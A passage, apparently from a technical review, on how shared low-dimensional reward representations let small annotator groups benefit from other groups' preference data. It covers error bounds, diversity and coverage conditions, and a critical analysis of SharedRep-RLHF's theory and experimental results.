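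About nine tenths of the remaining error in Niu and colleagues' rate comes from estimating the dimensions. Ten times as much data from the other groups would reduce the total from 0.055 to about 0.01, but would take 891,000 new comparisons. Ten times as much data from this group alone would reduce the total to about 0.046 and take 9,000 new comparisons. One extra comparison from the group itself reduces its error about 11 times as much as one from another group, because it improves the estimates of both the weights and the dimensions. A developer with a small budget should therefore spend it on comparisons from the small group.

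Groups with plenty of data have less to gain. Niu and colleagues' rate implies that joining helps a newcomer only if it has far fewer than N/K observations, which is 20,000 here. A separate model trained on 30,000 comparisons would have an error of about 0.033, which is below the 0.05 that comes from the shared dimensions. A developer could reasonably give a group that large its own model and still use its comparisons to fit B for the other groups.

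The same rate suggests how finely developers can divide annotators. If the 100,000 comparisons are split among more groups, the middle term, UdK²/N², grows. It is only 0.00025 with 100 groups, but it reaches 0.05, as large as the first term, with 20,000 groups of five comparisons each, and 0.125 with 50,000 groups of two each. So dividing the data into smaller groups barely affects the estimate of the dimensions until each group has only about K comparisons. The error in each group's own weights rises much sooner and is already 0.05 when each group has 100 comparisons.

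The example depends on having many groups of similar size. If one group supplied 99,000 comparisons and another supplied 1,000, the total would be the same, but two groups could not reveal five dimensions. Niu and colleagues give an example in which group sizes can differ and the rate still holds if the largest group is no more than about √(U/K) times the average size. With 100 groups (U) and five dimensions (K), the limit is about 4.5 times the average, up to an unknown constant, so a group that supplied most of the data would exceed it.

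### Sharper results from 2025 and 2026

For choices between two options, Cai and colleagues establish the best achievable rate for learning the dimensions. The squared error is of the order

d/(Nλ) + Ud/(N²λ²)

where λ measures how strongly the groups' preferences, taken together, express the weakest dimension. If all the dimensions are equally strong, λ is about 1/K and the formula reduces to the first two terms of Niu and colleagues' rate. The improvement is for uneven cases, in which earlier upper bounds also grew with the strength of the strongest dimension.

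Suppose 99 of the 100 groups care only about accuracy, and the last cares only about brevity. Then λ is 0.01, and the leading term is 100d/N, which equals d/N_u, the same order as the error of a separate model for the last group. Sharing does not help that group because the other 99 groups' choices contain no information about brevity. The earlier bounds were 100 times as large, which left open whether sharing could be much worse than a separate model here. Cai and colleagues assume equal group sizes, a known K, normally distributed features and exact sharing. Real data are unlikely to meet all of these conditions, so the result is better evidence about which quantities matter than about their size.

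The shortfall can shrink much faster with more data if the goal is only to identify each person's favourite answer. Under Park and colleagues' bound, halving the shortfall takes about four times as much data. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that halving it can take only a fixed number of additional comparisons, so the number needed for a shortfall of ε grows like log(1/ε). The proof requires each person's favourite answer to every prompt to beat all the alternatives by a minimum margin. The model then picks the right answer whenever the errors in its estimated rewards are small enough relative to that margin, and more data make larger errors less likely.

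The margin is a strong assumption for language models, because changing one word of the best answer usually produces another that is nearly as good. Kang defends it by arguing that a model may ignore imperceptible differences in quality, which is plausible for two paraphrases but less so for a long series of small edits that together turn a good answer into a bad one. The fast rate also requires a form of the diversity condition, as the slower rates do.

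These results all assume that the groups' rewards fit the shared dimensions exactly. Liu and colleagues, who let people's models differ from a common starting point only within a shared subspace, drop this assumption. Their bound has the same two parts plus two more terms. One depends on how much of everybody's preferences lies outside the best K-dimensional subspace, and the other on how far the particular person's preferences lie outside it. Neither term shrinks as each person supplies more data. An unusual group's reward model could therefore stay poor even if the shared dimensions suited almost everyone else.

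Liu and colleagues' method also gives each person a K × d₂ matrix of parameters instead of K numbers, where d₂ is one dimension of the parameter matrix that the method adapts. The part of the error that depends on the person's own data is therefore of order Kd₂/N_u. The extra parameters make the model more flexible, but they weaken the argument that a handful of comparisons is enough.

### Clusters instead of individual weights

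Park and colleagues also analyse an alternative that needs less computation, since training a language model for every person may be impractical. They first learn the shared representation, then divide people into G clusters and fit one set of weights to each cluster. As in MaxMin training with unknown groups, the method assigns each person to the cluster whose reward model best predicts their choices.

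Suppose 100 people make 20 comparisons each, there are five dimensions and B is known. By the same rough count as before, weights fitted to each person separately have a squared error of about 5/20, or 0.25. With four clusters of 25 people, each set of weights is fitted to 500 comparisons, and the error from limited data (the variance) falls to about 0.01. But every member of a cluster has the same weights, so the model is wrong about anyone who differs from the cluster's average (the bias). Clustering is better if the bias adds less than 0.24 to the squared error. If each person made 2,000 comparisons instead, individual weights would have an error of only 0.0025, and clustering would help only if the members' weights were nearly identical.

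More clusters reduce the bias, because each can contain more similar people, but they increase the variance. In Park and colleagues' theorem, the average shortfall is at most of the order

(G · K · log(N_u/K) / N_u + D² + error in the dimensions)^(1/4)

where N_u is the number of comparisons from each person and D measures the bias. For each person, the bias is the largest difference that any candidate reward model can show between how well it fits that person's choices and how well it fits the cluster's. D is the average over everyone.

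This theorem is weaker than the one for individual weights. Because of the fourth root, halving the part of the shortfall that comes from variance takes about 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. The variance term is also divided by the number of comparisons from one person, not the number from the whole cluster, so it does not capture the main advantage of clustering in the example above. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to needing a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of people to clusters. The theorem describes the trade-off, but a developer could not use it to choose the number of clusters.

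Park and colleagues tested both approaches on the five annotators who made the most comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, personal reward models and a version with two clusters both predicted choices significantly better than a single reward model did (p < 0.006). Training only a final linear layer for each personal model worked less well than also retraining the network's later layers.

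The result for personal models shows that the annotators differed, but it is weak evidence that one person's comparisons improved another's model. The researchers froze the shared representation, which was the first 70% of the network's layers, so the annotators' comparisons did not affect it. Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same five annotators is a better test, because everyone's comparisons trained the shared matrix. They report that two of their three versions beat both a single model for everyone and independent models for each person. Both of those versions were first trained on everyone's comparisons, so some of the benefit may have come from a better starting point. Every annotator in both experiments provided more than 5,000 comparisons, so neither experiment shows how much sharing helps a group that has only a few hundred.

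## Conditions for values to transfer between groups

One group's comparisons improve another group's model only under certain conditions. Most of these conditions come from research on multi-task learning, where a task is anything with its own prediction rule, such as recognising one kind of object in photographs or, in this case, predicting one group's preferences.

### The true rewards must fit K dimensions

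Every group's true reward must be a weighted sum of the same K scores. A group breaks this condition if it cares about something the model leaves out, or if how it values one score depends on another. For example, a group might want correct answers to be short and wrong answers to be long, because mistakes are easier to spot when the reasoning is written out. Its reward then depends on accuracy multiplied by brevity, which no weighted sum of the two can equal. A model with only these two scores might give the group a weight near zero on brevity, which would wrongly imply that it is indifferent to length when it cares about the length of almost every answer.

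More data would not reduce this kind of error, but adding a third dimension to the product would, if the features can represent it. Developers can therefore reduce the error by raising K, but only to a limited extent.

### K must be smaller than the number of groups

Suppose K ≥ U, and take any separate models θ_1, …, θ_U. The proof that a shared representation can reproduce them takes two lines:

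1. Let the first U columns of B be θ_1, …, θ_U and any other columns be zero, and let w_u have a 1 in position u and zeros elsewhere.
2. Then B w_u = θ_u for every group u.

The constraint therefore excludes nothing, so the best joint fit is each group's own best fit. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one doesn't help either, because the weights in the proof already meet that requirement. The proof assumes that the features are fixed. If developers also retrain the network that produces them, groups can still help each other through the features.

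When K is just below U, a shared representation has only slightly fewer parameters than separate models. It has K(d + U − K) free parameters, after allowing for the freedom to mix the columns of B. With ten groups (U), 4,096 features (d) and nine dimensions (K), it has 36,873, which is 10% fewer than separate models have. The main theorem of *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires K to be at most half the number of tasks. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) sets the same limit for agents that share an environment but have different rewards.

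With only two groups, K has to be 1. Both reward vectors are then multiples of the same vector, so unless one group is indifferent to everything, the groups must rank all answers in either the same order or opposite orders, which few real pairs of groups do. A developer with two demographic groups can avoid this restriction by treating each annotator as a group, as Park and colleagues do, and then averaging the weights within each demographic group.

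Another option is to allow as many dimensions as groups but penalise large entries in B and in the weights, so that the penalty, rather than a small K, limits the model's complexity. Du and colleagues show that sharing can still help if the groups' parameters are nearly low-dimensional. They measure this by the intrinsic rank, which is the square of the sum of the parameter matrix's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. If ten groups had singular values of 10, 5 and eight values of 0.1, the intrinsic rank would be about 2.

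### The weights must point in different directions

Arrange the groups' weights as the columns of a K × U matrix, W. Park and colleagues require

σ_K(W)² ≥ c · U / K

where σ_K(W) is the smallest of the matrix's K singular values and c is a positive constant. This is the diversity condition. Equivalently, for every direction a of length 1 in the space of weights, the sum of (a · w_u)² over all groups must be at least cU/K. If each group's weights have a length of about 1, the squared weights add up to about U, and an even split would give each direction U/K. The weakest direction must therefore receive at least a fixed fraction of an even share. The directions include mixtures, such as accuracy minus brevity.

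Three hypothetical populations, each with many groups, illustrate what this rules out. The strength of a direction a is the average of (a · w_u)² across groups, where w_u contains group u's weights for accuracy and brevity, in that order.

| Groups' weights | Strongest direction | Weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half (0.5, 0.5), half (0.5, 0.4) | 0.454 | 0.0014 |
| Half (0.5, 0.5), half (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

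The groups in the last row have opposite preferences about brevity, but they satisfy the condition perfectly because squaring removes the sign. Groups with identical weights reveal only one direction, accuracy plus brevity. A pooled model would serve those groups well, but their data could not help predict the preferences of a newcomer who likes long, accurate answers.

Near-agreement is almost as bad. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) proves, for linear regression, that no method can guarantee an error in the shared subspace smaller than the order of 1/√(νN), where ν is the strength of the weakest direction. By that rule, the population in the second row would need about 180 times as many comparisons as the one in the third for the same guarantee. If ν is zero, recovering B is impossible, because the missing column could be any vector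 at right angles to the others.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the idea beyond linear regression. It compares the extra loss from using a wrong representation, after refitting the weights, on average over the existing tasks and for the least favourable new task. The existing tasks are diverse if the new task's extra loss is at most the average extra loss divided by ν, plus a small constant. A representation that works well for the existing groups then cannot be much worse for a new group.

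Their version for logistic regression is the closest to the Bradley–Terry model. For a newcomer with m comparisons, joining groups with N_u comparisons each, the extra loss is at most of the order

(1/ν) · (√(dK²/N) + √(K/N_u)) + √(K/m)

Poor diversity multiplies the error from the other groups' data but does not change the last term, which comes from the newcomer's own data. The theorem also requires each existing group to have at least about d comparisons, which would be 4,096 for the features of LLaMA 7B. It therefore suits a small group joining several large ones better than a collection of small groups.

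Diversity matters only for the dimensions that a newcomer needs. If no existing group reveals anything about humour, a newcomer who doesn't care about humour loses nothing. Du and colleagues' main bound assumes that the newcomer's weights come from a distribution that favours no direction much more than the others. The bound for any particular newcomer can be up to K times larger, and a minority with one overriding concern gets only this weaker guarantee.

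Some methods need more than a full spread of preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a simple transformer to infer a simulated person's preferences from example choices, without refitting. Their theory assumes that both the people's preferences and the differences between answers span every direction. Accuracy was 93.6% for new people from the training population but 78.3% for people from a different one. Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible". This seems too strong, because their proof concerns a model that must decode everyone's choices with one fixed linear map. Fitting a new person's weights by logistic regression avoids this restriction.

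### Another group must care about the minority's dimension

Suppose ten groups judge answers by accuracy, brevity and whether they cite sources. Nine supply 11,000 comparisons each and do not care about citations. The tenth supplies 1,000 comparisons and gives citations a weight of 0.5. There are 1,000 features.

Once training has found that the nine groups' weights on citations are zero, their 99,000 comparisons do nothing for the citations column, and the tenth group has to learn it from its own data. The tenth group's squared error has three parts, by the same rough counting as before, with every constant set to 1:

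- **Accuracy and brevity columns:** 2 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.02
- **The tenth group's weights:** 3 / 1,000 = 0.003
- **Citations column:** 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

The total error is about 1.02, compared with 1 for a separate model. Sharing does not reduce the group's error, because learning the citations column alone adds as much error as learning a separate model.

It would be better to leave citations out. Ignoring them adds an error of 0.25, the square of the missing weight, for a total of about 0.27. This model is much better than a separate one, and it would look successful judged by overall error alone, but it omits the one thing that distinguishes the tenth group. Learning the citations column would reduce the tenth group's error only once that group had more than 4,000 comparisons of its own.

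If just one of the nine large groups also had a weight of 0.5 on citations, 12,000 comparisons would help estimate the column, and its error would fall from 1 to 0.083. A weight of −0.5 would reduce the error just as much. Small weights also help if enough people share them. If all nine groups had a weight of only 0.05, they would together provide about as much information as the tenth group does, and the column's error would halve.

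The amount of data behind each preference matters, as does the number of groups that hold it. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan account for this by averaging the squared weights over comparisons instead of groups. In the example, citations have a strength of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Counting each group equally would give 0.025, which overstates the strength tenfold.

### The answers must differ on the dimension

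Compared answers have to differ in the qualities annotators value. An annotator who values citations cannot show it when both answers cite the same sources. These qualities also have to vary separately. If every accurate answer is short, a preference for accuracy cannot be distinguished from a preference for brevity.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) shows how easily real data can fail this condition. It gives the example of people who tell a chatbot about a loss. Some would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model almost never writes the religious reply, annotators rarely get the chance to choose it.

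Zhang and colleagues studied two dimensions on which values vary around the world. One runs from secular to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning economic and physical security. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people within each country differed widely on both. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

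They then tested whether this affects learning. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always favoured one of the four values and chose between answers to PRISM prompts. Models fine-tuned on choices between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, did little better than the untuned model at expressing the favoured value. They then instructed a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Fine-tuning on choices between these answers raised win rates over the untuned model to around 70–90%.

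Each experiment used one simulated annotator with one fixed value, so averaging across groups cannot explain the failure. The remedy probably has limits, because the variety of the answers depends on what the model writing them associates with "diverse values". The answers could still omit concerns that are rare in that model's training data.

Du and colleagues require the variance of the existing groups' data to be at least c times the variance of the newcomer's in every direction, and the error from the shared dimensions grows in proportion to 1/c. If the variance of answer length in the majority's comparisons is a quarter of that in the minority's, c is at most 0.25, and that part of the error bound is at least four times as large as it would be with c equal to 1. The condition needs to hold only for a constant fraction of the existing groups. Guo and Moothedath build coverage into their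 algorithm, which, before estimating any rewards, finds a way of acting that produces variation in every feature.

Coverage also matters across topics. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If the majority compares only poems and the minority only recipes, the majority's data can show what brevity looks like in a poem, but neither group's data can test the assumption that the same column describes brevity in a recipe.

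### Group labels must be known or recoverable

Without group labels, opposite preferences about brevity can cancel out, making everyone seem indifferent to length. Shirali and colleagues note that one cannot learn even the average of people's rewards from anonymous choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who propose collecting ternary or other richer feedback.

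Extra structure can sometimes separate the groups without labels. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two unlabelled types of user who each follow a Bradley–Terry model over the same n items. The 2n − 1 unknowns are n − 1 scores for each type and one type's share of the population. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Four answers to a prompt give six probabilities for seven unknowns, and five answers give ten for nine. Separating the types from one prompt therefore takes at least five answers and many people comparing them. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. A linear reward helps by connecting different prompts, but the result then depends on the model being right. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' preferences without identifiers,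 with the number of annotators built into the model.

Telling the groups apart is much easier if developers know which choices came from the same person, even without knowing that person's group. In the earlier example, group 1 preferred the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to one with a page of background 88% of the time, and group 2 did so 12% of the time. Each time someone chooses the bare answer, the odds that they belong to group 1 rise by a factor of about 7.4, so three such choices raise the odds by a factor of about 400. Choices between the correct answer and the one that named Jacob Zuma would reveal much less, because both groups usually prefer the correct one. A few comparisons per person can therefore be enough if they are about something the groups disagree on.

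Group labels must also track preferences. Suppose a developer groups annotators by country, and in each country half the people like short answers and half like long ones. Every country's average weight on brevity is then zero, and the dimension disappears from the data even though everyone cares about it. If one country splits 70–30 and another 30–70, the average weights are roughly 0.2 and −0.2, instead of the 0.5 and −0.5 they would be if everyone within each country agreed. The dimension's strength depends on the square of the weight, so it falls by a factor of about six. Poor labels therefore reduce the diversity between groups as well as describing individuals badly.

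### Which conditions developers can check

Developers can check that K is smaller than U by counting. They can check coverage before anyone makes a choice, because it depends only on how the answers' features differ. The comparisons will not reveal preferences along directions in which these differences have almost no variance. To check coverage of a particular value, developers can have a language model score the answers for it, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their model was right about 86% of the time on secular versus traditional values and 78% on self-expression versus survival.

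To test the group labels, a developer can shuffle them among annotators, refit the model and compare its accuracy on held-out comparisons with the original model's. If the original model is no more accurate, the labels probably carry little information about preferences.

The diversity condition is harder to check. The singular values of the fitted weights mean little unless the columns of B are constrained, for example to be orthonormal. Noise also gives small non-zero weights to a dimension that nobody values. It is safer to fit B separately on two halves of the data and trust only the directions that appear in both.

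Developers can choose K by adding dimensions until accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving. They should measure accuracy separately for each group, since an overall figure would hide a small group's results. But if a group has 200 held-out comparisons and accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the test could easily miss a dimension that only that group values.

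Another test is to fit B without the small group's data, freeze it, and then fit only that group's weights. If the model predicts the group's choices clearly less accurately than when the group's data helped to fit B, that data is probably supplying some dimension itself. If accuracy is poor both ways, either the model lacks a dimension or the annotators are inconsistent. Asking annotators to repeat some comparisons would help to distinguish these explanations, because if their choices are consistent but the model can't predict them, they probably care about something that the model lacks.

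Asking annotators for reasons may be quicker than relying on comparisons alone. In a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. In the citations example, a few comments about missing sources could reveal the dimension long before the group had made 4,000 comparisons.

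## SharedRep-RLHF, a method built for small groups

SharedRep-RLHF uses a shared representation in the case where MaxMin training does worst, when the group with the lowest reward also has the fewest comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues released the method in September 2025 and published a shorter version at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. In most of their experiments, the resulting language model suited the small group better than one trained with separate reward models. Their explanation is much weaker than the results, because their main guarantees do not hold and, with only two groups, the limit on the number of dimensions cannot be what helped.

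### The method

SharedRep-RLHF builds its reward model on a pretrained language model whose parameters stay fixed. A shared linear layer, B, takes the language model's features and feeds one output layer, or head, for each group. If each group has a separate reward model instead, each head takes those features directly. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that developers know which group made each comparison. Their theory also assumes that each group's weights are non-negative and sum to one.

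Training the language model follows the MaxMin approach with one addition. The algorithm looks for the language model π that maximises

min over groups u of { E[r̂_u(x, y)] − η · Γ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

where r̂_u is the estimated reward of group u. The new term, η · Γ(π), is a form of pessimism, which serves the same purpose as the cautious training in Park and colleagues' theorem. It penalises answers that the comparisons provide little evidence about:

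Γ(π) = √(mᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m)

Here m is the average feature vector of π's answers, λ is a small constant, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over all N comparisons, where z is again the difference between the two answers' features. Γ is large when m points in a direction along which the compared answers rarely differed. The multiplier η shrinks as N grows.

This term is of limited help to a small group. It is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst off. It is also calculated from everyone's comparisons together. If the majority's pairs of answers varied widely in length and the minority's hardly varied at all, length would count as well covered in Γ, even though nobody would know what the minority thinks of long answers. A penalty based on each group's own comparisons would be larger for the minority. The experiments may not have used the term at all, since the published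 training settings include a value for β (0.05) but none for η.

### An error bound that ignores the size of the group

The theory rests on Lemma 3.3, which is Lemma 2 in the AAAI version. Leaving out a small regularisation term, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's error satisfies

‖B̂ŵ_u − Bw_u‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / N)

The left side is the typical error in group u's predicted reward gaps, measured over all groups' pairs of answers. The same bound for a separate model uses N_u instead of N and covers only group u's own pairs. If the lemma were true, sharing would make the bound ten times smaller for a group with 1% of the comparisons.

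The objections to the theory that follow are new analysis, not a published critique, but each is short enough to check by hand.

The lemma cannot be true as stated, because it covers groups that supplied no comparisons. Suppose B has one column for accuracy and one for brevity, the majority supplies a million comparisons, and a second group supplies none. The data would be the same whether the second group cared only about accuracy or only about brevity, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases. More comparisons from the majority would not help. Excluding empty groups does not repair the lemma. If the second group made ten noisy choices, there would still be some chance of mistaking one preference for the other, and that chance would not shrink as N grew. Park and colleagues' lower bound, which depends on N_u, supports this conclusion.

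The mistake is in one step of the proof. Let Δ_u be the error in group u's parameters. The proof contains a sum over all comparisons, in which each z multiplies the Δ_u of the group that made the comparison. The next line moves Δ_u outside the sum, as if every group had the same error vector. This would be valid for a single reward model fitted to people who all had the same reward, and the result is Zhu and colleagues' bound for that case, which contains neither K nor U. When there are as many dimensions as groups, fitting the shared model amounts to fitting separate models, so the lemma would give separate models the accuracy they are supposed to lack.

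Keeping the groups' errors apart gives a bound on their average instead:

Σ_u (N_u / N) · ‖Δ_u‖²_Σu ≤ C · P / N

P is the number of free parameters in the joint model, and Σ_u is the equivalent of Σ for group u's own comparisons. Constants may differ from those above, and the formula omits the term in δ. The average weights each group by its amount of data, so a large error in a small group's model hardly affects it. If one group had all the error, its squared error could be as large as C · P / N_u. With two groups and at least two dimensions, P is 2d, so the bound for each group is about 2d/N_u. The bound for a separate model is d/N_u, which is slightly better. A useful guarantee for a small group needs the conditions described earlier and, like Park and colleagues' bound, a term that depends on the group's own data.

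Mukherjee and colleagues also present a theorem that compares the two methods directly. It states that, when the two methods lead to different language models, the separate model's shortfall exceeds the shared model's by at least

ρ_min · ξ_u − (a term that shrinks as N grows)

where ρ_min is the probability of the rarest prompt. To find ξ_u, one takes each permitted reward model, picks the prompt on which it best separates the answers, and notes the smallest reward gap between any two answers to that prompt. ξ_u is the lowest such gap across all permitted models. These include the model with B = 0, which gives every answer the same reward, so ξ_u is zero. The theorem assumes that ξ_u is positive, which is impossible. With ξ_u at zero, the formula gives a negative number, which is compatible with separate models being better. Excluding B = 0 would not help, because B could still be as close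 to zero as one liked.

### The worst-off group and the least decided group

MaxMin training has to work out which group is worst off. To analyse how much data this takes, Mukherjee and colleagues look at the answers that a language model would give after training on one group's reward alone:

ν_u(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_u(x, y) / β)

The entropy of this distribution is low if one answer dominates and high if many answers are about equally likely, as happens when the group has only weak preferences. According to Lemma 4.1 (Lemma 3 in the AAAI version), the worst-off group under the MaxMin objective is the one with the highest entropy.

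Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes how well off the group is but not its entropy. Suppose a prompt has two answers, y and y′, which the original language model gives equally often, and β is 1.

| | Reward for y | Reward for y′ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Group 2 | −8 | −10 | 0.37 |
| Group 2, with 20 added to each reward | 12 | 10 | 0.37 |

Whatever the language model does, group 2's average reward lies between −10 and −8, so group 2 is worst off. But group 1 has the higher entropy. Adding 20 to group 2's rewards makes group 1 worst off without changing the entropies.

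The proof loses the constant when it drops the factor that makes each group's probabilities sum to one, and this factor differs between groups. The proof also replaces the cross-entropy between the trained model's answers and ν_u with the entropy of ν_u. The two quantities generally differ unless the trained model's distribution is ν_u, and one language model cannot match several groups' different distributions at once.

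In the AAAI version, Mukherjee and colleagues keep the lemma but acknowledge in a new remark that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to a constant. They argue that assuming linear rewards makes it meaningful to compare rewards between groups. The lemma still fails under this assumption. If a developer subtracts the average feature vector from every answer's features, the rewards remain linear, but each group's rewards shift by a different constant. This can change which group is worst off without changing any predicted choice or entropy.

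The paper's main theorem uses both lemmas to give a number of comparisons that is supposed to bring the language model within ε of the best MaxMin value. This number is the larger of two quantities. One grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary RLHF. The other is the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group, and it grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap in entropy between that group and any other. Halving Δ multiplies this second quantity by at least 16 when the gap is small. But because constants don't affect entropy, Δ can be small when one group is much worse off than the others, and large when the two worst-off groups are almost equally badly off.

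The theorem would be of little practical use even if both lemmas held. With 100-token answers, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and an entropy gap of 10, the factor that depends on the gap is more than 6 trillion. The theorem also requires training to pick exactly the right group, even though picking the wrong one makes little difference when two groups have nearly the same low reward whatever the language model does.

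### Experiments with simulated groups

Errors in the theory do not prevent the method from working. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on three tasks, each with two simulated groups.

| | Film reviews | School mathematics | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's values | Brevity | 20% correctness, 80% brevity | 30% helpfulness, 70% harmlessness |
| Minority's values | 70% positive sentiment, 30% brevity | 20% correctness, 80% Socratic style | Helpfulness |
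| Language model | GPT-2, already trained on film reviews | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | TinyLlama 1.1B |
| Reward model's network | GPT-2 | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 large |
| Dimensions (K) | 2 | 16 | 2 |

In the first task, the language model continues a review from its first two to eight tokens. In the second, it solves problems from GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics questions. The Socratic style here means elaborate, step-by-step reasoning with guiding questions. The dialogue task uses 10,000 prompts from a conversation dataset that Anthropic released.

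Automatic scoring programs replace human annotators. They rate both answers on the qualities in the table and always choose the one with the higher weighted total. Real people are less consistent, so a minority group of real people would probably need more comparisons to get the same results.

The next table gives the average score of the trained language model's answers, judged by each group's true standards. "Separate" means MaxMin training with separate reward models, and "shared" means SharedRep-RLHF.

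| Task and minority's share of the data | Minority, separate | Minority, shared | Majority, separate | Majority, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
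| Mathematics, 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |
| Dialogue, 10% | −0.057 | −0.030 | −0.221 | −0.244 |

For comparison, MaxMin training with the true rewards gave 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority on film reviews, 0.415 and 0.784 on mathematics, and 0.032 and 0.442 on dialogue.

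The shared model gave the minority a higher score in nine of the eleven settings. The clearest success was on film reviews, where the minority's gain shrank steadily from 0.097 when it supplied 1% of the data to 0.052 when it supplied 20%, as one would expect if sharing made up for a lack of data. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the shared model still gave it a slightly higher score than separate models did when it supplied 20%.

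The mathematics results are erratic. Separate models scored 0.239 for a minority with 1% of the data but only 0.137 for one with 5%. The shared model's score for the minority was highest at 1% and lowest at 20%, and separate models did better for the minority at 15% and 20%. More data from a group should not make its model worse, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The published margins of error on this task are only 0.002 to 0.004, but they probably reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs.

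On film reviews, the majority benefited at every share of the data supplied by the minority. On mathematics, the majority's score fell from 0.687 to 0.609 when the minority supplied 5% of the data, and fell slightly at 15%. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' statement that the shared model maintained or improved the majority's mathematics scores in all settings.

In the dialogue test at 1%, the minority's score rose by 0.055, but each of the two scores has a margin of error of 0.024, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. The majority's score fell by 0.210. MaxMin training is supposed to raise the lowest score, which was the majority's with both methods, so the shared model did worse on the measure it was built to improve. The same happened at 10%, by a smaller amount. Judged by the worse-off group's score, the shared model did better in seven of the eleven settings, instead of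 nine.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured each model's win rate, the percentage of the time its answer scored higher than the answer of the model trained on true rewards.

| Task and minority's share of the data | Minority, separate | Minority, shared | Majority, separate | Majority, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 21.38 | 25.26 | 26.67 | 21.31 |
| Film reviews, 5% | 25.21 | 26.01 | 34.25 | 15.37 |
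| Film reviews, 10% | 28.31 | 31.80 | 40.14 | 31.95 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 23.97 | 31.49 | 16.52 | 26.04 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 19.92 | 29.72 | 1.91 | 7.25 |
| Mathematics, 5% | 4.93 | 25.32 | 30.42 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 11.43 | 28.90 | 4.69 | 8.15 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 30.52 | 24.92 | 10.42 | 7.86 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 31.65 | 22.76 | 3.18 | 8.2 |
| Dialogue, 1% | 33 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dialogue, 10% | 30 | 32 | 46 | 44 |

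The gain of up to 20% in win rate reported in the abstract comes from the mathematics test at 5%, where the separate models did unusually badly. On film reviews, the majority's average score and win rate often moved in opposite directions. At 5%, for instance, its average score rose from 0.567 to 0.670 while its win rate fell from 34% to 15%. This could happen if separate models produced some very short reviews, which won, and some very long ones, which pulled the average down. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a higher majority win rate may reflect bias towards the majority, but that cannot explain why the majority's average score was lower.

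### Where the film-review gain came from

The paper does not report brevity and sentiment separately, but the published scores allow a rough estimate if both groups' scores measure brevity the same way. The majority's score measures only brevity, which makes up 30% of the minority's score. At 1%, the shared model's brevity was higher by 0.248, which accounts for 0.3 × 0.248 = 0.074 of the minority's gain of 0.097. More positive reviews account for the remaining 0.023. At 20%, brevity accounts for the whole gain, and the reviews became slightly less positive.

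The minority therefore gained mostly on brevity, which both groups value. This result would be expected if the majority's comparisons helped the minority's reward model learn to judge brevity, but also if the majority's priorities influenced that model and made it give too much weight to brevity. In this task, the second effect would do the minority little harm, because it likes short reviews too.

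The majority's own gain is harder to attribute to better data, since the majority supplied at least 80% of the comparisons. A language model trained to satisfy a poor model of the minority's preferences might serve neither group, so improving the minority's model could help both. This explanation is most plausible when the minority supplied only 1% of the comparisons. At 20%, the minority's model should have had enough data to learn a preference as simple as brevity, yet the gap in brevity between the two methods was almost as large as at 1%.

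### What could explain the gains

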